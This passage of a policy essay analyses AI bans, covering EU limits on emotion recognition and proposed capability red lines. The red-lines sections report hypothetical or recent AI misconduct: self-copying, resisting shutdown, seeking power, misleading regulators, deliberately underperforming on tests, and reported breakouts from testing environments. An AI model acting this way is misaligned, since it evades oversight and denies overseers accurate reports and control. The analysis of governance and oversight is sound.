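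Text-only analysis falls outside the ban because it doesn't use biometric data. Article 5 doesn't state this limit, but the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system does, and the Commission applies it to both for consistency. The ban therefore covers inferring a worker's mood from her typing rhythm, but not from the words she typed.

This boundary between inferring emotions from text and inferring them from faces or voices has little to do with how well the methods work. In El-Tawil and colleagues' tests, models that read transcripts predicted whether speakers felt good or bad about as well as a model that listened to their voices, doing slightly better on one set of recordings and slightly worse on the other. A manager who gives a chatbot the team's messages and asks who is resentful is asking for much the same inference that webcam software makes, from evidence that may be no better.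 The best defence of the boundary is that people choose their words, at least at work, and have less control over their faces.

Other limits of the ban are unclear. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* asks whether an employer could use video calls to predict which employees intend to resign, because the ban mentions emotions but not intentions. The Dutch data protection authority thinks the ban covers both.

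### Whether a detector that worked would be acceptable

Marda and Jakubowska, who wrote for the rights groups ARTICLE 19 and EDRi before the Act passed, argue that emotion recognition will never work and that it would violate human dignity even if it did. They add that a person has no way to disprove a system's reading of her feelings. A man whom police mistake for a thief can show that he was elsewhere at the time, but a person wrongly labeled as angry has no similar evidence to offer.

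As with facial recognition, better technology could answer one objection while strengthening the other. Barrett and colleagues leave open that software could recognize emotions more accurately by combining faces with voices, bodies and context over long periods. That would answer the scientific objection, but it would also require watching people much more closely, which strengthens the objection about dignity. An employer who could tell which workers resented their boss would have a more dangerous tool than one who was guessing.

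The EU's ban would still apply, at least on paper, even if such an improvement undercut the scientific reason legislators gave for it. The ban has no exception for accurate systems, so a company could not escape it by producing a good study showing that its system works.

The medical exception is harder to reconcile with the science, because if software can't tell what people feel, it's odd to trust it with patients. Certification as a medical device gives some protection, since a manufacturer has to support its claims. The safety exception has no equivalent requirement, although the Commission suggests that employers get an expert opinion first.

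A law based only on invalidity would be more like GAO's recommendation and would prohibit use until there is valid evidence. For emotion recognition, that evidence would have to include data on false alarms in real workplaces and comparisons with people's own reports, and cover the groups of people the employer hires. The prohibition would apply to every sector and would end for any product that met these requirements.

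### Why not treat it as fraud?

If a product doesn't work, the obvious remedy is to punish the seller for lying about it. Microsoft once advertised software to detect emotions, which it said were "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions". It has since withdrawn the feature. Laws against misleading advertising already exist, and they do not require legislators to decide which branches of psychology are sound.

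But the call centre buys the product, while the agent it harms never saw the sales brochure. EU law on unfair commercial practices protects consumers, so it is poorly suited to software that one business sells to another. The call centre may not feel cheated if the scores give it a convenient reason to dismiss people. A careful vendor could also avoid lying by advertising that its software agrees with trained human raters, which may well be true.

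Data protection law is a better alternative. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the EU's privacy rules by using AI to analyse the emotions of employees and customers, and ordered it to stop analysing emotions in voice recordings. The case is a fair argument that the ban was unnecessary, and the decision also protected customers, whom the ban does not cover. However, the authority had to weigh the bank's interests against those of its staff, and other regulators would have to do the same for each employer. With a ban, regulators don't have to do this and employees don't have to argue about psychology.

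### Police and borders

The EU's reason for protecting workers from emotion recognition applies at least as well to suspects and asylum seekers. A person at a border has nowhere else to apply, unlike a call centre agent, who can look for another job. Yet the high-risk rules allow police and border guards to use emotion recognition. The EU's own data protection bodies had called for a general ban, with exceptions for uses such as health and research.

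The EU had already funded iBorderCtrl, an experiment that tried to tell from travellers' faces whether they were lying. In the recital, legislators explain why they included work and education but give no comparable reason for leaving out border control, and this is the weakest part of the ban.

Supporters of the compromise can argue that a worthless product should fail the accuracy requirements for high-risk systems, but that depends on how accuracy is measured. If vendors may measure it by agreement with human raters, current models could score well even if nobody had checked their outputs against what any traveller felt.

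### Lie detectors and character readers

The Commission lists lie detectors among the police uses of emotion recognition, and the case against them is at least as strong, given what GAO found about human observers. But researchers can test a lie detector properly if they use real lies with something at stake, because whether a statement is true doesn't depend on how anyone reads the speaker's face. A rule that required proof before use would therefore be fairer to lie detectors than to emotion recognition, where there is no agreement on what would count as proof.

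Inferring character from faces has the opposite problem, because a model can easily match people's judgments even when those judgments have no basis. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* reports that when OpenAI's GPT-4o was asked to choose between faces, it picked the one that fits the human stereotype of competence in 88% of trials. A company could present this as a successful test, but it only measures how well the model has learned a prejudice.

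EU law bans only some of these tools. Software that scores a job applicant's face for honesty or diligence seems to fall outside Article 5, because neither trait is an emotion, a prediction of crime or a sensitive characteristic, such as race, that the article protects. The software would instead count as high-risk hiring software. HireVue, which sells video interviews, dropped facial analysis without a ban, but Article 5 does not clearly stop a competitor from offering it.

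The argument for banning AI that lacks a scientific basis could also apply to human judgment. Interviewers judge character from faces every day, and the evidence that they do it well is poor. Nobody proposes to ban interviews, partly because an applicant who makes a bad impression on one interviewer can try another. If all employers buy the same software, she will get the same wrong score everywhere.

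## The case for capability red lines

Supporters of capability red lines worry about harm from AI systems that work well. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, or keep copying itself after its operators try to shut it down, becomes more dangerous as its engineering improves. Records of failed products, which greatly helped the campaigns against face searches and emotion recognition, don't help this case. Campaigners argue instead that developers should never create certain abilities, because the harm may be irreversible once someone misuses one or a system uses it unprompted.

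### Five limits from Beijing

The scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 proposed five red lines, which IDAIS published as a list to build on. In condensed form:

1. No system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. This covers exact copies and also new systems of similar or greater ability.
2. No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
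3. No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
4. No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
5. No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

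The lines on self-copying, cyberattacks and deception are capability red lines, while the line on power-seeking is a behaviour red line. The line on weapons depends on how much help people get, so a model that contained the relevant biological knowledge but reliably withheld it might comply. Deception is on the list because inspectors would learn little about whether a system crosses the other lines if it can hide what it can do.

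The scientists also proposed ways to enforce the red lines. Governments would register models and training runs above a threshold of computing power or capability, so that they knew which models existed on their territory and could stop them from spreading. An international audit would compare each country's rules with a global standard, and a country that fell short would lose access to global markets. But the thresholds only determined what developers would have to register. The scientists defined the red lines with words such as "unduly" and "substantially", and left it to later research to make the lines measurable.

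### An open list with a deadline

Eighteen months later, a larger and more varied group signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. They urged governments to agree on red lines and have them in operation, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The call leaves the definition of those red lines to talks between scientists and diplomats, and its organisers offer examples without endorsing any. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* mocked the decision to leave the details, "kinda the hard part", to governments.

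That criticism is fair, but the campaign would have had fewer signatures if it had proposed a fixed list. Its supporters include PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most powerful systems, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that builds large models and publishes them for anyone to download. These two probably wouldn't sign the same detailed list.

The wording of the campaign's examples determines whether a red line covers development or only deployment. The campaign suggests forbidding anyone to develop or deploy a system that can copy itself without human authorisation. For weapons of mass destruction, it suggests forbidding only deployment. A developer could therefore build a model that helps design nerve agents, provided it didn't deploy the model, but could not build one that can copy itself without authorisation, even under tight security.

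*Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), the campaign's launch announcement, cites biological weapons and human cloning as precedents. Neither fits capability red lines very well. The UN's declaration on cloning is not binding. The Biological Weapons Convention is binding, but it lets laboratories keep dangerous agents for peaceful purposes, so it restricts the purposes for which people hold the agents more than the agents' capabilities.

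The campaign is more specific about enforcement. A treaty would contain the prohibitions, and national regulators would license advanced systems, audit them and punish violations. An international technical body, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear sites, would check compliance worldwide.

### From a ban to a threshold

By September 2026 some of the same campaigners had settled on one limit. Two organisers of the earlier campaign, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, wrote the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) with AI Safety Connect, which convenes events on AI safety. The three groups ask governments to limit recursive self-improvement until developers can do it safely. In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces more capable AI, and each generation speeds up the next.

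The limit on self-improving AI was chosen to allow more time for every other rule. Governments need years to deal with the other dangers, and AI already advances faster than institutions can respond. Self-improving AI would widen that gap.

The Beijing scientists also covered self-improvement, but their test was whether a human approved and helped. That test is easy to pass, because an engineer can click "approve" on each of a model's experiments without slowing the research. A threshold would instead measure how far self-improvement had gone. Companies already have such thresholds, but, as the three groups complain, they "set, measure, and judge their own limits". The groups want governments to turn these private limits into a common one that outsiders verify.

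Under this plan, an independent authority could require developers to show that their most capable systems meet safety requirements, including those they use only internally. Auditors would decide what to test and could publish their findings. Governments would open negotiations on thresholds immediately and prepare ways to shut systems down in a crisis.

Other campaigners still want an outright ban. Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI* is a petition against designing any system so that it can copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. It sets no threshold for these bans and no conditions for lifting them. It would permit superintelligence, however, once there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

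### What the leaders asked for

Three days before the statement on self-improvement, the leaders of Norway and Finland launched their own call. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had explained the reasoning a week earlier, after a researcher at the AI company Anthropic warned publicly about the speed of development. In Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), Støre argued that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products.

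*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the Finnish president's office, opens with recent cases of AI systems getting around testing safeguards and breaking into real-world systems. In it, leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators who get enough access to judge the risks. They also want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

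The leaders took up the campaigners' idea of measured thresholds but left out the prohibition, so a model that crossed a threshold would trigger a meeting instead of a ban. A supporter of red lines can still count this as progress, since it is difficult to agree on a threshold and on who will measure it, and states could add a ban later. But if the campaigners are right about the harm, a meeting called after a model has acquired a dangerous ability may come too late. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), speaking for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, welcomed that week's calls at the UN for pacing and coordination but said the urgency required practical solutions.

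### Harms that nobody can undo

The case for forbidding an ability has four steps, and at each one campaigners have to show that a milder remedy would fail.

The mildest remedy is to wait for harm and punish whoever caused it. Societies have learned to manage cars, drugs and aircraft largely this way, by writing better rules after accidents. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, fears that with AI "we may not get a chance to learn from our mistakes".

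The case for red lines depends on harm so large that it leaves nobody able to fix the rules afterwards, or makes fixing them pointless. Permanent harm alone is not enough, since deaths caused by bad drivers are permanent too and nobody proposes a red line for cars. If each new frontier model carried a 1% risk of such a disaster, a figure chosen purely for illustration, the risk would add up to about 40% over 50 models. With ordinary disasters the total would be lower, because regulators would tighten the rules after the first one and later models would be safer, but for a disaster of this kind that would be too late.

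Governments have accepted at least that the danger is possible. According to the British government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the EU and 27 countries, including the United States, agreed in Seoul in 2024 that "severe risks could be posed" by models that meaningfully help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons. China did not sign the agreement.

But without an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, the argument would justify banning any technology that someone can imagine causing one. Delay can also do permanent harm, since patients may die waiting for a drug that a stronger model would have found. Campaigners can reply that they want to forbid only a few abilities with little legitimate value. This is convincing for unauthorised self-copying, which hardly any customer wants. It is less convincing for advanced biology, and least convincing for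 self-improvement, which some developers hope will lead to such drugs.

### Abilities that every product inherits

Advocates of capability red lines argue that a government that accepts the danger cannot control it by regulating uses alone. Suppose a thousand companies build tutors, coding assistants and customer service agents on one developer's model. If the model can help someone make a pathogen, that ability is present in all thousand products, though none of the companies asked for it. A regulator would have to watch every company and its customers to police uses, but only the developer to police abilities.

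The danger lies only partly in the model, though the case for capability red lines assumes it lies there. Companies can filter their products' answers and limit what the products connect to. A model that cannot reach other computers cannot copy itself to them, even if it has learned how. A company can also turn a harmless model into a dangerous product by giving it new tools or extra training. A rule based only on the original model would therefore restrict some safe systems and miss some unsafe ones.

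Filters protect less well against weapons misuse than against self-copying, because a person seeking help with a weapon can try all thousand products and needs to get past only one filter. Cutting off network access is more dependable than filtering, but it removes much of what customers pay for in an agent. The argument from inheritance is therefore strongest where the danger is knowledge that a model can convey in plain text.

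### Copies that nobody can recall

A developer cannot recall a trained model once its weights, the file of numbers that make it up, have been published or stolen. Anyone who has the file can copy it and run the model on their own computer, where the developer cannot update it, see what it is doing or switch it off. They can also retrain it to drop its refusals. A rule that a model must never help with weapons then depends on the good behaviour of everyone who has a copy.

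The campaigners' favourite precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention. They point out that its inspectors oversaw the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. But destroying a shell is permanent, whereas deleting one copy of a model gives no assurance about the other copies.

This step, however, supports a narrower rule than the campaigners want. If the weights stay on the developer's own servers and customers use the model over the internet, the developer can correct or withdraw it within hours. That is a reason to forbid publishing dangerous models and to require strong protection against theft, but not obviously a reason to forbid building them. A developer might even want such a model to find security flaws before criminals do.

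Campaigners reply that no company can be sure of keeping out a determined state's intelligence service, and that a system that can copy itself might release its own weights. Security measures are a reasonable precaution against outside thieves, but less so against a system that can work to defeat them from inside. This second concern explains why the campaign's examples set a stricter rule for self-copying than for help with weapons.

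### Testing before release

A ban is useful only if someone can detect a breach in time. Campaigners think this is easier for dangerous capabilities than for banned uses. A developer can test whether a model helps with weapons design before any customer uses it, while governments mostly punish banned uses afterwards. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

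A test can prove that a model has an ability much more easily than it can prove that the model lacks one. Testers who fail to get a dangerous answer may have prompted the model poorly, and a user with a better prompt or tools may succeed a month later. A model might also perform worse on purpose when it detects a test, which is the problem behind the Beijing red line on deception.

The Beijing scientists dealt with this uncertainty by placing the burden of proof on developers. But if nobody can prove that a very capable model lacks an ability, developers cannot meet that burden, and a narrow red line becomes a halt on all the strongest models. PauseAI would welcome that halt, but many of the people who signed the same call would not. A workable rule has to set a standard of proof short of certainty, which leaves some chance of missing a dangerous model.

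For self-improvement, a test before release also comes too late, because a developer can use a model for research for months without releasing it. The three groups behind the September statement therefore want the rules to cover internal use, while the leaders asked only for testing before deployment.

### Where the deadline stands

Governments will almost certainly miss the campaign's deadline, since less than four weeks of 2026 remain. On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That framework could arrive almost a year after the deadline, and it need not contain any red lines. The next day he urged the Security Council to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods for verifying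 their risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports.

The organisers had also described a more modest goal for the end of the year, either a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing states launching talks on a binding treaty. The leaders' call comes closest to such a statement, but exploring an institution is a smaller step than negotiating a treaty.

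Twenty-two leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission, signed that call at its launch. Three days later AI Safety Connect counted more than 27 heads of state and government. The United States and China were not among the first signatories. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted the day after the launch that Britain, France, Japan and India were not among them either, although Britain's prime minister hopes to broker a global agreement when his country chairs the G20.

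France then produced its own declaration. In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), Stanciuc reports that six countries and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it in November. The signatories promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but set no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA criticized the declaration as weak. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

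These absences matter more for capability red lines than they would for a use ban. A city that bans face searches protects its residents even if the next city allows them, but a country that forbids self-copying AI gains much less if a laboratory abroad builds it, because the copies can cross the border. The campaigners cite the treaties against landmines and nuclear weapons to show that smaller countries can make binding law without the great powers. They can, but the nuclear treaty has not removed any warheads from the countries that refused to join. The Beijing scientists' proposal to restrict market access would give smaller countries more leverage over American and Chinese developers, who want customers there, but none over a developer that kept its most dangerous model for internal use.

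Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* predicted in September 2025 that American opposition would be the main obstacle to red lines. The US government has since preferred voluntary promises at home. In September 2026, AI executives signed an accord at the White House to police themselves. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) described the accord as "morally binding".

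Washington has been more willing to talk to Beijing. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). In November Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). One example Bessent gave is that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how this will work. Even if they do, the rule would only limit how armies use AI, and would leave developers in both countries free to build systems with any capability.

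## The case for both kinds of ban, and the case for neither

A government that bans facial recognition searches by police can also limit what AI laboratories build, and many people want it to do both. Others want neither, including some who think AI could be very dangerous but doubt that prohibitions would help. They want governments to enforce existing laws, make companies disclose more and punish whoever causes harm instead.

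### Why someone might want both

The simplest argument for having both kinds of ban is that each covers harms the other misses. A ban on face searches would not stop a model from copying itself across the internet, and a limit on self-copying would not have kept Angela Lipps out of jail. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* include both kinds in their examples. They suggest limits on self-replication and help with weapons of mass destruction, as well as bans on AI for mass surveillance and social scoring, AI that poses as a human, and weapons that kill without meaningful human control.

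Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, has come to a similar view. In February he warned that AI could deepen inequality and amplify bias (Sharma, *AI must be based on inclusivity, accountability and global standards*, 2026). In a September speech he also warned of an existential risk and called for agreed limits on advanced AI and independent checks (Katanich, *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’*, 2026). In the same speech he backed an urgent ban on weapons that can kill without human involvement (Global Issues, *AI*, 2026).

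A week later Türk wrote an open letter about the governments that host frontier companies. He wanted them to verify what AI systems can do, and to make companies report serious incidents and assess their effects on human rights, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). Because these are duties rather than prohibitions, his support for dealing with both dangers is clearer than his support for any particular capability red line.

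The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) reports that Türk wants the rules for frontier models "grounded in international human rights law". That law suits people who want both kinds of ban, because a state's duty to protect its residents is the same whether the threat is a runaway model or software that wrongly cuts off their benefits. *В ООН призвали к срочным мерам из-за беспрецедентных рисков со стороны ИИ* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, reports that Türk also fears huge datasets and new surveillance tools are eroding privacy on a scale that may be irreversible. Campaigners usually make that argument about catastrophe. Surveillance is easier to reverse, though, because a later government can delete a face database, while nobody can delete every copy of a stolen model.

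Both kinds of ban also need inspectors. In its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Institute for Human Rights and Business asks for binding rules on risk disclosure, independent audits and red-teaming (adversarial testing). Campaigners against dangerous capabilities want much the same rules.

The main disadvantage of seeking both kinds of ban in one agreement is that it becomes as hard to reach as its most contested item. China might accept a limit on self-copying AI, but a real ban on mass surveillance would require it to dismantle systems it relies on. All 193 UNESCO member states, including China, adopted a recommendation in 2021 that calls for such a ban, but it isn't binding. Supporters of both bans can avoid this problem by pursuing them in separate laws, but they would lose the large coalition that a joint campaign brings.

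### Who has signed

The rights advocates who signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* include Mary Robinson, who once held Türk's job as UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, and Thibaut Bruttin, the head of Reporters Without Borders. Paradigm Initiative, an African digital rights group, signed as an organisation. The scholars Kate Crawford and Gary Marcus signed as individuals, although both are better known for criticising the AI industry than for warning about AI that copies itself. The organisers deliberately left any mention of extinction out of the text because they expected it to put off most of the heads of state and organisations they wanted as signatories.

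EDRi, AlgorithmWatch, Amnesty International, the AI Now Institute and the ACLU were not on the list of signatory organisations in July 2026. None of them appears to have publicly refused to sign, and they may be missing only because nobody asked them.

Other alliances have been easier to form. The UN human rights office, the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Future of Life Institute cosponsored a forum in New York in September 2026, where ministers and UN officials called for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons. These weapons are an obvious shared target because they threaten both civilians' rights and human control. Both PauseAI and American teachers' and actors' unions back *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement on keeping humans in charge of AI. In March, a group of AI leaders, Nobel laureates and former heads of government convened by The Elders (2026)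 urged governments to regulate AI companies, saying the harms were "already visible, and expanding rapidly".

### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harm

Some rights groups have objected to the emphasis on catastrophe. AlgorithmWatch (2024) argued that policymakers should concentrate on benefits and harms that affect people today instead of future opportunities and risks, which are often speculative. Legislators have limited time, and the more they spend on a hypothetical superintelligence, the less they have for problems such as arrests based on false facial recognition matches.

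Critics also object to who is giving the warnings. When more than 350 AI professionals declared in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, Amnesty International's *Global* (2023) pointed out that the signatories included the heads of the companies building the technology. Amnesty added that those companies already had the power to prevent harm, and that human rights groups had already worked out how a company should check its effects on people. In June 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic warned about self-improving AI, critics called the warnings fear-mongering or a calculated attempt to impress investors, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up*.

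Companies' interest in making their products sound powerful doesn't make the warnings false, and many of the people giving them have nothing to sell. OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's head of security signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asks for binding limits on companies like theirs. A company that only wanted publicity would have chosen a statement like the one from 2023, which committed its signatories to nothing.

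The evidence is mixed on whether attention to catastrophe takes time away from present harm. The EU added two use bans in July 2026, when AI companies' warnings were already in the news, so lawmakers can at least act on present harms while catastrophe is under discussion. Türk's letter covers disinformation, surveillance and existential risk together. But the red lines campaign's own workshops give the critics some support. Its organisers report that the same six dangers came up at every workshop: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. Mass surveillance is not among the six, although it is on the campaign's list of examples and European rights groups have fought it for years.

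One possible reason is that several of the governments represented there use surveillance technology themselves. If negotiators drop surveillance from a treaty to save the limits on capabilities, the critics will have been right, and people who want both kinds of ban will have helped build a coalition that delivered only one. If use bans keep passing while governments negotiate over frontier models, the charge of distraction will look weak.

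### Relying on existing law

People who oppose both kinds of ban can argue that ordinary law already applies to AI. An employer who rejects applicants because of their race breaks discrimination law whether a manager or a program did the sorting. A vendor who lies about a product commits fraud, a hospital that trusts a faulty system may be negligent, and anyone who builds a nerve agent commits a crime, with or without AI's help. Rules about outcomes also don't need rewriting when the technology changes. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, a binding treaty that opened for signature in 2024, takes a related approach. It is meant to keep AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law without regulating any particular technology.

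Existing law has already stopped some of the AI uses that campaigners want banned. Without any special ban, American regulators stopped Rite Aid from using facial recognition, and Hungary's data protection authority stopped a bank from analysing emotions in customers' voices. But both cases began after the companies had used the software on the public. Lawsuits can also be slow. Alain Vizcay Osorio was arrested in 2024, and his lawsuit over the arrest didn't survive a motion to dismiss until November 2026. He at least knew that software had identified him, while a job applicant who gets a rejection email usually doesn't know whether software was involved.

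Existing law is less suited to catastrophic risks. LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* sorts the powers the US government might use against risks from frontier models by how promising they are. It puts the laws on biological and chemical weapons, which seem the most relevant, in the less promising group. The more promising powers include export controls, emergency economic powers, consumer protection and the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Most of these are broad, discretionary powers. They let a government act against a dangerous model but don't specify in advance what a developer may not build.

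Making companies pay for the harm they cause also works badly if the harm is too big to pay for. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion releases a model that contributes to a disaster costing $10 trillion. The developer can lose at most 1% of the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to be careful than if the disaster were a hundredth of the size. Compulsory insurance would help, but no insurer could cover the rest.

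A single case could show that existing law is not enough, if a developer announced that its next model gives amateurs substantial help with a biological weapon and no authority had the power to stop the release. For ordinary uses, the equivalent would be a pattern of cases in which people prove that an AI system harmed them but lose in court because no law applies.

### What AI researchers think of red lines

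Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to, three worked elsewhere in industry, nine were academics and two worked at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were divided on whether red lines were a good response.

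The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that, if crossed, should trigger "a big response" from developers or governments. That is looser than a ban, so a researcher who supported red lines might still oppose bans. Even the supporters saw practical problems, and three objections came up across the group.

The interviewees' first concern was how to define a red line. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger but is hard to measure. A score on a specified test is easy to measure, but a harmless model could pass the test and a dangerous one could fail it. A forecasting researcher told the interviewers that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk.

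Participants also worried about verification and enforcement. One frontier company researcher expected checking compliance to be "a nightmare". It is also unclear where self-improvement begins, since compilers, which translate programmers' code for the machine, have long made software faster automatically. Some participants thought enforcement would need authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. If they are right, anyone who wants both kinds of ban has a serious problem, because governments would have to break the ban on uses to enforce the ban on capabilities. Much depends on whether inspectors could watch a few large data centres instead of everyone who owns a computer.

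Their remaining objection was that a limit could come too early and block useful work, or come too late to be useful. A frontier company researcher thought that AI might soon pass whatever threshold governments chose and that it would turn out to be "not that big of a deal". Another researcher, who had left a frontier company, made about the best short case for red lines in the study, calling them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Companies have a harder time arguing their way around a crude rule.

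Five of the 25 participants clearly preferred transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research. Transparency would be valuable because 17 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their strongest research systems for internal use. But a government would learn from a report only what has already happened. Officials would still have to decide whether to stop the work, probably in a hurry and against the wishes of a powerful company. Supporters of red lines want officials to make that decision beforehand.

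The researchers' objections are more useful than the number on each side. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and about one in seven agreed to take part, so the 25 may not be typical. The study describes them as split on red lines in its summary and as sceptical in its conclusion; "split" fits the interviews better. Some participants may also have changed their minds since the interviews, which took place before OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 that their models had broken out of testing environments.

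The objection about timing also applies to use bans. Cities that banned facial recognition in 2019 because it was inaccurate were judging software that vendors have since replaced. Legislators can deal with this by giving a ban an expiry date, so that its supporters have to make their case again. An expiry date is riskier for a capability limit, since a legislature could let the limit lapse simply by being slow. The objection would be much weaker if researchers found that thresholds written several years ago still separated dangerous models from harmless ones.

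### What bans give up

Police and AI companies both argue that bans would deprive the public of something valuable. London's police cite the arrests their cameras have led to, and OpenAI cites an automated researcher that could speed up scientific discovery. OpenAI treats self-improving AI as a goal, and in June 2026 it predicted that such AI would arrive by March 2028. Daily Sabah reports OpenAI's argument that society can make AI safe with guardrails, as it did cars with seatbelts and speed limits. The comparison holds only if the early accidents are survivable, which campaigners for capability red lines deny.

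The loss from a ban is the benefit that people can't get in a permitted way. A government could measure this loss for facial recognition by giving some police districts live cameras and others the same money for extra officers, then counting how many wanted people each group caught. If the districts with cameras did no better, the police argument against a ban would fail. If they did much better, supporters of a ban would have to say openly that protecting privacy justifies catching fewer wanted people. For self-improving AI, the test would compare research that AI runs alone with research in which people direct each step. Limiting the first kind would sacrifice little if the second produced nearly as many discoveries.

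Türk rejects this kind of trade, writing that nobody should have to give up their human rights "in exchange for claims of technological progress". His argument holds for absolute rights such as freedom from torture, but human rights law lets governments interfere with privacy when the interference is necessary and proportionate. The court that upheld the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition found that the policy met the law's requirements. So someone who wants a ban without exceptions has to argue either that no benefit could justify scanning a crowd, or that governments can't be trusted to judge when it is justified. The second argument is more persuasive, and Hungary's decision to allow facial recognition at banned Pride marches is good evidence for it.

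## Whether a ban needs documented harm

Campaigners against police facial recognition can name people who went to jail because of it. Although opponents of self-copying AI cannot name anyone it has hurt, they don't think they should have to. Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie, who heads CeSIA, wants developers to prove in advance that their systems will stay within the limits. Fast Company's *The time for AI self-regulation is over* (2025) reports his fear that a few powerful organisations could cross a dangerous threshold before any law is in place, and that remedies afterwards may come too late.

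Legislators who require documented harm before passing a ban will seldom ban anything harmless, but they will always act too late for the first people hurt. This delay is far more serious if the first case could be a catastrophe.

Neither side keeps to one standard of evidence. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites deceptive and harmful behaviour that AI systems had already shown, as well as future dangers. Rights advocates have supported bans on practices that had few known victims.

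### Bans made in advance

The EU banned social scoring mainly because of what governments might do. No EU government was giving its citizens a general score for good behaviour when legislators wrote the ban. The European Commission describes the practices banned in Article 5 as violating fundamental rights "by their inherent nature". On that view, social scoring is wrong in itself, so banning it doesn't require evidence that it has hurt anyone.

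The Commission asks for more before it will consider a new ban. The practice must undermine rights and escape the existing bans, other EU law must leave a gap, and the Commission looks for substantial evidence. For example, several respondents to its consultation wanted to ban emotion recognition in migration. The Commission saw no immediate need because it lacked evidence that the rules for high-risk systems would fail to protect people. But those rules had not yet started to apply, so nobody could have produced that evidence.

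### What the Commission counted

For its May 2026 review of Article 5, the European Commission consulted member states and the public, and searched a database of AI incidents. At a meeting in May 2025, most member states saw no need to change the list of bans, and nine said the same in writing. Their reason was that there was little experience to judge the bans by, not that the list was complete. The bans had applied for only three months by the meeting, and no authority could enforce them until August 2026.

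The public consultation drew 547 responses, and just over 10% of them proposed new bans. The Commission counted people who skipped the question as satisfied with the list, so the remaining responses are weak evidence of support for it.

The OECD's database uses AI to collect reports of incidents, mostly from the news. It held 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025. Almost half fell outside the AI Act or under other EU laws. The Commission looked more closely at about 30% of the total, and roughly two thirds of those, some 750, involved practices that were already banned or might deserve to be.

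This search exposed a gap in the existing bans. Many incidents involved sexual deepfakes, including images of children, and the bans on manipulation didn't cover them because the software does not manipulate the people it depicts. Legislators banned both kinds of material in July 2026. A system based on documented harm should work this way, but it was slow, with the new bans taking effect 18 months after the last incident in the Commission's sample.

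The Commission excluded hypothetical incidents and considered only damage that had occurred or was reasonably likely to occur. A near miss might qualify under this standard, but a danger without precedent would not. A database built from news stories also misses harms that nobody notices.

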